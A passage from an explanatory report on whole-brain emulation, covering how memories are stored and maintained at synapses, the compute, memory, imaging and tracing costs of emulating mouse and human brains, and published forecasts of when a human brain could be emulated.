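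This form of learning, called sensitisation, makes the animal more responsive in general. The injected RNA could therefore have made sensory neurons more excitable without carrying any information about the shocks, much as a stimulant drug could. A more convincing experiment would transfer a specific association, such as a learned avoidance of one smell but not another. In the 1960s, several researchers also reported transferring memories between flatworms or rats by feeding or injecting material from trained animals, but other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the results.

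The nucleus is also a poor place to record which of a neuron's thousands of synapses should be strong, because a change in gene activity affects the whole cell unless another signal directs the gene products to particular synapses. That signal would then hold part of the memory.

Glanzman has a second reason for doubting synaptic storage. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025), his laboratory at first thought it had erased a sea slug's memory by blocking a molecule that maintains synaptic strength, but later restored it. A change in the nucleus could have preserved the memory in the meantime, but so could a pattern of connections, as in Ryan's mice. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, accept that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but don't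 consider the matter settled.

### How a memory outlasts its proteins

Synaptic storage also poses a puzzle, which Francis Crick raised in 1984. Cells break down and replace most synaptic proteins within days or weeks, but memories can last for decades. If a synapse replaced half its copies of a protein every three days, about one in 650 of the original copies would remain after four weeks.

Todd Sacktor of the State University of New York has spent three decades studying one candidate, an enzyme called PKMζ (PKMzeta). Unlike most related enzymes, PKMζ stays active without a continuing signal. It strengthens a synapse by keeping extra glutamate receptors there. In 2006, Sacktor and André Fenton reported that blocking PKMζ erased month-old memories in rats. In 2013, two other groups bred mice without PKMζ, and the mice remembered normally. Sacktor and Fenton replied in 2016 that another molecule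 takes over in these animals.

A later experiment supports their reply. In *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues removed PKCι/λ, the closest relative of PKMζ, from the hippocampus of mice that already lacked PKMζ. The mice had to avoid a section of a rotating platform where they received shocks. They learned this within a 30-minute session but showed no sign of remembering it a day later, whereas mice that lacked only PKMζ did remember. The enzymes therefore seem necessary for keeping this kind of memory. The work comes from the laboratories that proposed the theory, so replication elsewhere would still be valuable.

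PKMζ lasts only hours to days, and it is not obvious how it reaches the right synapses. *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a second protein, KIBRA, solves both problems. KIBRA holds PKMζ at synapses that have been active, and when one of the two proteins breaks down, the other can stay and bind a replacement.

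The researchers tested this with two substances that block the bond between the proteins. In slices of hippocampus, both reversed the strengthening of synapses that had received strong stimulation, but didn't affect other synapses in the same slice. Mice injected a day after training lost their memory of the shock zone. The memory was still absent after the substance should have cleared, but the mice could learn a new location as well as untreated ones. One of the substances also erased the memory when injected four weeks after training. Neither substance had any effect in mice without PKMζ, so general brain damage is an unlikely explanation.

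A single PKMζ-KIBRA pair would eventually separate, and free PKMζ breaks down quickly. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the pairs join into clusters of three or more. If one protein in a cluster breaks down, the rest act as a template for its replacement. The structure-prediction program AlphaFold 3 produced a plausible arrangement for such a cluster, and a drug that should prevent the pairs from joining erased a four-week-old memory. The drug experiment used only five mice per group and doesn't show the clusters directly.

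### Do these molecules hold information of their own?

Synapses that belong to a memory differ from those that don't in how many KIBRA and PKMζ molecules they have, but the molecules themselves are the same at every synapse. PKMζ works by adding receptors, and stronger synapses tend to be larger, so much of its effect should be visible under an electron microscope. An emulation could then set each synapse's strength from its size and store it in an ordinary variable. Computer memory doesn't decay like a protein, so the emulation wouldn't need KIBRA to maintain the stored strength.

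One exception is how long a memory lasts. Two synapses might have the same size and strength on the day of the scan, but only one might have the clusters that would preserve its strength for years. An emulation that treated both synapses alike would at first remember the same things as the original, but would later forget different things. Amoah, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3*, pursue a similar idea about how memories last in *Aplysia*, that persistently active enzymes maintain them at specialised synapses.

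Staining a brain for PKMζ would not fully solve this. Tsokas and colleagues found that their drug had no effect on mice's fear of a particular chamber, so even normal mice maintain some memories in another way. Glanzman's objection also still stands in part. The mice that lost their memory were retrained on a new location, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reminder of the old one would have brought the memory back, as happened in his slugs.

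### What neuroscientists believe

In *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of short essays by specialists, several prominent memory researchers declared a "clear consensus" that particular groups of synapses store the engram. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim with a survey in late 2024, which 312 neuroscientists answered. Of these, 33 had published work on engrams or related topics, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

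Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible if the molecules are needed to work out how strong a synapse is. Fewer respondents (45.6%) thought that a static snapshot that included every biomolecule would be enough to read out a specific memory, and 32.1% did not.

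The survey also asked about a brain preserved with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which chemicals fix the tissue before cooling. Respondents had to assume that the procedure went perfectly.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could it yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, using recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
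| Could it do so with detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells? | 62% |

Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few respondents held a view near the 41% median. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the conference group (30% compared with 50%), although the difference could be due to chance. Respondents also tended to expect other neuroscientists to agree with them, which may explain why some saw a consensus.

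Only 12.1% of the engram specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, so the sample may not be representative. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited bias towards brain preservation enthusiasts. For comparison, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, put the question about connectivity to people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 81% agreed, which is a little surprisingly low given how much their work depends on the claim.

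### Learning at several speeds

Even if synapses hold a person's existing memories, an emulation also needs rules for how synapses change. Several processes change them at once, at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse temporarily releases more or less neurotransmitter after recent spikes | Wrong responses to rapid sequences, such as speech |
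| Minutes to a few hours | Existing proteins strengthen or weaken a synapse | No record of the past hour |
| Hours to weeks | New proteins make the change last; neurons also adjust their overall excitability | No memory the next day; activity may drift too high or too low |
| Days to weeks | Spines and synapses form or disappear, and myelin changes | Learning limited to existing connections |

The best-known rule for lasting change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. It uses the time difference Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one, with Δt positive if the sender fires first:

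Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible increase and decrease, and τ₊ and τ₋ determine how close together the spikes must be to have much effect. If the sender fires just before the receiver, it may have helped to cause the receiver's spike, and the synapse strengthens. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. If A₊ and A₋ are 1% of the synapse's original strength and both time constants are 20 milliseconds, the synapse strengthens by about 0.6% when the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, but by less than 0.1% when it fires 50 milliseconds before.

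Small errors in such a rule can build up quickly. Suppose that each second the sender fires once 10 milliseconds before the receiver and once 10 milliseconds after it. With the values above, the two changes cancel and the synapse's strength stays constant. If the model's A₋ is 1% too low, the synapse gains about 0.006% of its starting strength each second, or 22% in an hour. After a day it would be six times as strong as it started.

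Real neurons have slower processes that counteract this runaway growth, and an emulation would need them too. These processes would keep overall activity within bounds, but they wouldn't necessarily restore the right differences between synapses, and those differences hold the memories.

The spike-timing rule is an approximation. Researchers worked it out largely from cells in dishes and brain slices, using regular pairings that a living brain rarely produces. It has no term for neuromodulators, although norepinephrine and dopamine affect what an animal remembers, and it ignores the different rules that apply on different dendrites. Molecules matter more for learning rules than for storage. For example, *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that mice have impaired spatial memory if certain neurons lack the protein KIBRA, but also if those neurons have about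 two and a half times the normal amount. A model that recorded only whether KIBRA was present would miss the effect of having too much.

### What a frozen emulation loses

In a frozen emulation, an event affects only the variables that can still change, such as voltages, calcium levels and temporary changes in neurotransmitter release. Some of these effects fade within a fraction of a second, and even the slow astrocyte signals fade within minutes.

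Neurons can keep a piece of information for longer by exciting each other in a loop, which is one explanation of how people hold a phone number in mind. But new thoughts or sleep can disrupt the loop. Once it stops, the network has the same connections as before the event, so it can't reconstruct what happened.

The mice without either enzyme had a milder loss than a frozen emulation would have. They could still learn during a session because only the later stage of synaptic change was missing, while the emulation would lack both the early and later stages. It would be worse off than most people with amnesia, who can often still learn new physical skills with practice. The emulation could keep written notes, but it would have to reread them each time and would never get better at using them.

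A frozen emulation might be useful for a short task that relies on what the original person already knew. It might be easier to build, because its makers could ignore most of the table above. It is uncertain how long it would behave normally, since perception and attention may depend on synapses that adjust within seconds or minutes. An emulation could include those temporary adjustments and have each synapse return to a fixed baseline, but it still wouldn't form lasting memories.

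### Measuring change when the scan destroys the tissue

To learn an update rule, researchers need to know the state of a synapse, the activity it then receives, and its state afterwards. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy show a synapse in the most detail, but both work on dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to measure the same synapse before and after that activity.

Researchers can follow synapses in a living animal with light microscopes, as Wright and colleagues did in the mouse motor cortex. But this works only for a limited number of synapses near the brain's surface, and it reveals little about their molecules. Researchers could also train many animals and scan each at a different time. The scans would show how synapses change on average, but not how any one synapse changed. An average can hide the relationships that make individual cells work, as it does in the crab's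 neurons.

A scan does contain some natural experiments. If one axon forms two synapses close together on the same dendrite, both have received the same spikes and been exposed to nearly the same local voltage. If they are almost the same size, the rule that set their strengths must be fairly consistent. If their sizes differ greatly, the rule must depend on chance or on something the scan doesn't show. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate how precise the rule is, but not to identify it.

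The most direct approach is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in known patterns and examine their molecules at different times afterwards. Each cell would still provide only one final snapshot, but researchers could prepare many similar cells and control their history. The cost would depend on how many measurements the rules require. Because cells in a dish lack normal input, sleep and hormones, researchers would also have to test the resulting rules in living animals over weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues call their own coverage of plasticity only a glimpse of a vast topic, and the whole-brain models built so far mostly leave plasticity out.

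## What would each level of detail cost to scan and run?

A computer has to update every biological detail in an emulation as it runs, and researchers have to measure each detail's value in a brain or find a rule that predicts it. One task can be much harder than the other. Norepinephrine signals, for example, take little compute to simulate but are hard to measure.

### Counting the operations

Most of the computation comes from synapses:

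FLOP/s = number of synapses × updates per second × operations per update

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirement for a human brain with 170 trillion synapses and neurons of five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. Each synapse temporarily releases more or less neurotransmitter after recent spikes, and one update takes about eight operations. The program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second:

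1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The neurons add only about 3 × 10¹⁷, or 2%, because there are about 2,000 synapses per neuron. That average is well below the 10,000 of a typical cortical neuron because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses.

Most of these updates do very little. A cortical neuron fires roughly one to five times a second, so in nearly every step no spike reaches a given synapse, and its state simply decays along a predictable curve. An event-driven program ignores the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates all the decay at once. With one spike a second and ten operations per spike, the synapses need far less:

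1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is 8,000 times lower than the first figure. However, ten operations are enough only for a simple synapse of fixed strength. The synapses in the five-compartment scenario have several decaying variables, so an exact update would take closer to 100 operations. The saving also shrinks if neurons fire more often, and the program needs extra time to track the spikes.

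The programming method also determines how much the choice of neuron model matters. If the program updates every synapse at every step, replacing five-compartment neurons with point neurons reduces the total computation by only 2%. With simple event-driven synapses, the same change reduces it from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the program has to update it at every step even when the synapses are event-driven.

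### What each detail adds

The same arithmetic gives rough resource estimates for other details. The table assumes 86 billion neurons, with one astrocyte and one spike a second for each neuron. The workloads are illustrative.

| Detail | Assumed workload | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 5,000 operations per neuron per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Simple event-driven synapses | 10 operations per spike | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
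| Dendritic branch units | 30 per neuron, each as demanding as a point neuron | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments | 3.5 million operations per neuron per second | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Slow astrocyte signal | One variable per cell, 10 updates a second | 9 × 10¹² |
| Local astrocyte signals | One variable per ten synapses, 10 updates a second | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Diffusing chemicals | 100 chemicals in each 0.1-millimetre cube, 10 updates a second | 1 × 10¹³ |
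| Spike-timing plasticity | 100 operations per spike at each synapse | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Leaving out neuromodulators or slow astrocyte signals would therefore save almost no computing power. Compartments need the most computing power, but not every neuron needs them. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a human-scale model in which 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which a point neuron describes well. Using five compartments only for the model's 16 billion cortical neurons would reduce the computing power needed for compartments to about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

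Some existing models are far more detailed. *CoreNEURON* (2019) reports that each neuron in the Blue Brain Project's reconstruction of a piece of cortex is modeled with an average of about 20,000 differential equations. If each equation took ten operations every 0.1 milliseconds, 86 billion such neurons would need about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

### Published estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates rise steeply with the level of detail. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked a different question and reached a much lower figure than most of those estimates.

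| Source | What the computer has to do | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Perform tasks as well as a human brain, by any method | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 3 | Track the average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Level 4 | Track individual spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Run five-compartment neurons, updating every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | Track ion channels and voltages throughout each cell | 10²² |
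| Level 6 | Add neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ |
| Level 7 | Add proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| Level 8 | Add the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Level 9 | Add the location of those complexes | 10³⁰ |

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. A machine could match it using processes unlike the brain's, so this figure is not an estimate for emulation. One of Carlsmith's four methods comes closer to one, because it counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce what people can do. It gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for ordinary signalling between neurons and learning. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other signals wouldn't add much, which fits the low figures for slow chemistry in the previous table.

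The roadmap's level 5 figure is so high partly because it assumes about one compartment per synapse, or 10¹⁵ in total. At 1.2 million operations per second each, the compartments alone need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If a few dozen branch units per neuron are enough, the requirement is closer to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

### Why memory runs out first

Event-driven updating reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because an idle synapse uses as much memory as an active one. If each synapse needs 16 bytes, enough for four 32-bit numbers, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. With event-driven synapses, a five-compartment emulation would need about 4,500 of these chips for the arithmetic but 34,000 for the memory.

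Simulating plasticity could double the memory required, to about 5.4 petabytes, because the emulation would have to store a record of each synapse's recent activity. That is roughly all the fast memory in El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

Moving the data is also slow. A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second has to read 27 exabytes of data a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take 9 million chips. Event-driven updating solves most of this problem, although it reads scattered data, which is slower than reading data in order.

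According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that is about 240-fold for processing, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for connections.

Comparisons with AI data centres can therefore mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their estimate for emulating a human brain with xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 H100s could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That figure assumes the use of circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, which suit language models but not the sparse activity of a brain. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same chips reach about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, half of what the five-compartment scenario needs without event-driven updating.

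At $2 per chip per hour, 34,000 chips would cost $68,000 an hour. A rough estimate that one author posted online in 2026 allows for plasticity and gives 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The lower end assumes that engineers can delete most of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in an emulation.

The delay in sending messages between chips limits how fast an emulation can run, and adding chips wouldn't remove it. At the speed of a real brain, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each 0.1-millisecond step and exchange spikes. At 100 times that speed, they have one microsecond, but *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

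Spikes take time to travel along axons, so a simulation doesn't have to deliver them immediately. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average delay was about 76 steps, so the program could send many spikes before they were due. It also bundled spikes into larger packets. The average message was only 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

### The largest simulations so far

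In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which it built with the University of Electro-Communications and other partners and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. Simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

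Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 petaFLOP/s for the Fugaku run, less than 2% of what the machine can achieve on a standard test. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, which comes to about 26 billion operations per neuron. At that rate, a human cortex of 16 billion neurons would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run in real time.

Arkhipov expects a similar model of a macaque brain, with about 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But the mouse model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and Arkhipov stresses that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

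The human-scale model by Lu and colleagues, published in its final form in 2024, has far simpler neurons. It contains 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips most AI systems use). One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. Memory limited how many neurons each GPU could hold. The neurons have at most about 1,000 synapses each on average, and the model omits synaptic learning and signal delays.

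Despite its size, this model doesn't meet the minimum for an emulation, because it has no synapse-level connectome. Lu and colleagues inferred the wiring from MRI scans of one team member, dividing the brain into about 24,000 volumes with an average of 3.6 million neurons each. The simulated blood-oxygen signals had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the person's resting brain, but only after the researchers adjusted synaptic strengths to fit those signals. For a visual task, they fitted the input to the visual cortex in the same way, and the average correlation across the brain was 0.53.

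In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a larger run on LineShine, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the 18,432 nodes it used. How fast spikes can be delivered depends mostly on memory speed, so much of the machine's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Feng and colleagues also avoided storing synapses. Their model draws its connections at random from statistical distributions, so whenever a neuron fires, the program can regenerate its synapses from the same random seed. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test. An emulation of a particular person couldn't use this method for connections that hold that person's memories, because no random seed would reproduce them. The method also works only if synapses never change.

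### Imaging a whole brain

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. Using 20-nanometre voxels would cut this to 0.3 zettabytes but make the thinnest axons harder to follow.

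Data volume is probably not the main obstacle. Scanning the brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. This would reduce the data to about 5 terabits a second, or 19 exabytes over the year. Particle detectors at CERN already produce several thousand terabits a second before filtering.

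Imaging takes much longer. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, including interruptions. At the higher rate, twenty of these microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. Expansion microscopy has so far been slower. LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope.

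| Method | Microscope-years for a mouse brain | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 370 | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with a faster light microscope (one author's rough estimate) | 7 | 16,000 |

The last row assumes that engineers can combine LICONN's resolution with a type of microscope that records voxels 56 times as fast but currently at lower resolution. At about $250,000 each, 16,000 such microscopes would cost $4 billion. The same author estimates that preparing a human brain in one-cubic-millimetre blocks would take about 1.5 hours of hands-on work per block, so all 1.2 million blocks would take about 1,000 people a year.

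Electron microscopy would be far more expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues give a cost of $1,000 to $5,000 per hour for an advanced instrument. At those rates, imaging would cost $0.7–3.5 billion for a mouse brain and $1.7–8.3 trillion for a human one. The 16,000-microscope estimate comes with a lower figure for a human brain, nearer $100 billion, based on the price and upkeep of the microscopes. The true cost would depend heavily on how cheaply the microscopes could be built and run in large numbers.

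### Tracing the neurons

Software then has to trace every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. This reconstruction cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing 86 billion human neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues use benchmark budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome, or about $14 per neuron, and $100 billion for a human one, or about $1 per neuron. They project that the cost per neuron could approach $1 by 2030.

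Mammalian neurons are harder to trace than fly neurons. Correcting the local part of one mouse pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. People spent 39 person-years on the female fly connectome, or about half an hour per neuron. By 2025, people had fully corrected only about 2% of the neurons in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

AI is rapidly reducing this cost. A system called PATHFINDER sped up correction 84-fold on high-quality images, according to its developers. If it did as well on the pyramidal neurons, 40 hours of work would shrink to about half an hour, and $400 to about $5. Molecular barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of proteins so software can match separate pieces of the same cell, could help too. But researchers don't yet have a way to deliver them to almost every neuron in a mammal's brain.

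### Each round of labels adds another scan

Expansion microscopy can show receptors and ion channels as well as wiring, but a microscope can distinguish only about four to six fluorescent labels at a time. To use more labels, researchers wash out the first set, add another and image the tissue again. Imaging time therefore grows with the number of rounds, and the amount of data grows with the number of labels.

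At five labels per round, surveying the roughly 150 human neuropeptide receptors would take 30 full scans, or 480,000 microscope-years even at the faster speed in the table. By contrast, tracking 100 diffusing chemicals would add less than 1% to the computation for even the simplest emulation.

Researchers could reduce the work in several ways. They could image the labels more coarsely than the wiring, since they don't need to trace thin axons in every round. They could also predict some molecules from the structural images, as the LICONN team did for proteins on both sides of a synapse. The cheapest option would be to measure most receptors in a few reference brains and assign typical values by cell type, though this would miss some individual differences.

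Testing these choices is cheapest in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. One aim would be to learn which measurements are worth the expense.

### The cost of measuring plasticity rules

Researchers would have to learn plasticity rules from separate experiments, such as stimulating neurons grown in dishes. According to the source of the faster-microscope estimate, each measurement would cost $30 to $100 if laboratories automate the work. A million measurements would then cost about $100 million, including equipment, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion.

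Nobody knows how many measurements the rules would require. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical environments and at ten different times afterwards. That takes a million measurements, or 100 million if each combination needs 100 repeats because the cells vary. Measuring the rules could then cost more than the cheapest proposed scan. Growing each batch of neurons also takes one to three months, however much money is available.

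Molecular simulations could replace some of these experiments, but the same author estimates that each simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Researchers might need fewer simulations than experiments, though, because a simulation shows every intermediate state, while a destructive experiment shows only the last.

If people share most of their plasticity rules, researchers would pay for these measurements only once, but each person would still need a separate scan. But genes and drugs can alter how people learn, so an emulation of a particular person might need some rules adjusted to that person's proteins.

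## When could a human brain be emulated?

Forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to the 2120s. They differ partly because they use different methods and partly because they define success differently.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses a statistical model to estimate when a human brain could be emulated. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists for dates in their 2024 survey on memory. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) bases its forecast on technology trends and conversations with dozens of experts. The Allen Institute also gave a rough date in May 2026, but this is not an independent forecast because it appeared in an article about the 2025 report that Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote.

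| Forecast | What counts as success | Date for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | A one-to-one model of a human brain's functions, running in real time | Median 2064; middle half of results 2053–2080 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | Behaviour indistinguishable from that of the brain it copies | Median 2125; 10% chance by 2075, 90% by 2200 |
| Schons, 2026 | A generic human brain that behaves like a real one in a virtual body | Late 2040s, with error bars of 20 to 50 more years |
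| Allen Institute, 2026 | A model that behaves as it does for the same reasons as a real brain | "Likely a few decades away" |

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 biostasis practitioners, who gave no date for human brain emulation. On average, they estimated a 62% chance that emulation could ever revive someone preserved by 2025, and 14 of them expected emulation to arrive before the other proposed methods of revival.

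### How the forecasters got their dates

Sandberg's model draws uncertain quantities at random, works out when an emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run picks a level of detail, usually close to the roadmap's level 5 (ion channels and voltages), a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future trend in computer prices. It also assumes that serious work on scanning whole brains begins within 30 years and then takes about a decade. The time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model varies much more. An emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

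T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The median of 2064 covers only the runs that succeed. In another 20% of runs, computers never become powerful enough. With older data on computer prices, the median for successful runs is 2059, but 51% of all runs fail.

Both versions assume that computer prices eventually stop falling. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticises the earlier version for assuming that prices approach a floor by about 2040. Sandberg also tried a steady exponential fall with no floor. This moved the median to 2115, because the long-run trend is slower than the progress of recent decades.

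Computers now look like a smaller obstacle than they did in 2014. Powerful enough computers are the last requirement to be met in 56% of the main model's runs, but the largest AI data centres already have enough memory for an emulation with five compartments per neuron. If that much detail is enough, the date depends on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg warns that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after decades in which outsiders see no progress.

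Schons expects an accurate emulation of an insect or larval fish within three to eight years and a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s. Schons calls the mouse and human dates optimistic, and both depend on success with the smaller animals. With the full error bars, the human date could be as late as the 2090s. The first emulations would combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't have any particular person's memories.

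The surveyed neuroscientists were much more cautious. Their median date for a worm emulation was 2045, more than a decade after Schons expects a fly emulation, and their median for a mouse was 2065. Their standard was stricter, since a model worm had to be indistinguishable from a real one. They also answered in 2024, before the recent advances in automatic tracing and expansion microscopy. Their median for a human is less precise than it looks, because the survey offered no dates between 2095 and 2125 or between 2125 and 2150.

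Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looked back at a 2014 collection of essays by neuroscientists and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". Mineault also found that turning neuroscience into treatments is still hard, so faster tools don't guarantee faster results.

### How extra detail moves the date

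Suppose a biological detail multiplies the work by a factor k, and the cost of that work falls by a factor r each year. A project with a fixed budget then has to wait an extra

t = ln k / ln r years.

A hundredfold increase in work delays emulation by about 14 years if r is 1.4, and by just under seven if r is 2. For example, the 30 scans needed to survey the human neuropeptide receptors would delay it by ten years at r = 1.4 and five at r = 2. If researchers can estimate receptor levels from cell type instead, there is almost no delay.

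The value of r is very uncertain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 to $100 since the 1980s, which gives an r of only 1.14. At that rate, it would take 34 years to offset a hundredfold increase. But in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost at least $7 billion, and Schons now sees a way to make one for $100 million. That implies an r of about 4 and a delay of just over three years. This second value of r is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing two estimates for a project that nobody has carried out.

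Extra detail doesn't always delay an emulation. A tenfold increase in work causes no delay if funding also rises tenfold. Extra detail also causes no delay if it affects a part of the project that would have finished early anyway. For instance, adding dendritic branch units requires more computation, but this wouldn't delay the emulation if the brain scan were still years away.

### When no instrument exists

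The formula applies only if researchers can already make the measurement and just need it to become cheaper. If no instrument can make it, there is no cost to multiply by k and no trend from which to estimate r. The delay is then the time it takes to invent a method and make it practical. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, took about ten years before it could trace dense wiring in brain tissue.

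Past growth can be a misleading guide to when researchers could record the activity of every neuron in a human brain. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points a second. Optical methods can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million data points a second. Schons estimates that a human brain would require 17.2 trillion data points a second. If the growth of the past 40 years continued, recordings would reach that rate in about 55 years.

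Light scatters in tissue, so optical methods reach only the outer millimetre or so of a large brain, however fast the camera. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through. Schons therefore expects modellers of large brains to infer activity from structure and molecules, a method that is still speculative.

Sandberg accounted for this kind of uncertainty by giving his estimate for the neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years. He admits that researchers may not learn which past projects the problem resembles until it is too late for a forecast.

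### Three cases

The table gives rough dates for a generic human mind if research continues at about its present pace, without a large acceleration from AI.

| What the emulation has to capture | Rough date |
|---|---|
| Wiring, with typical properties for each cell type | Early to mid-2040s at the earliest |
| Also compartments, neuromodulators and measured learning rules | Late 2040s at the earliest, possibly the 2090s |
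| The states of individual molecules throughout the brain | No reliable date; probably not before the 2060s, and perhaps never |

Schons says an emulation must include some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and wiring that changes with activity, so Schons's forecast fits the second case best. The date for the first case is based on the assumption that these additions make up nine tenths of the work, so dropping them would save three to seven years. The same error bars apply, so the first case could also take until late in the century.

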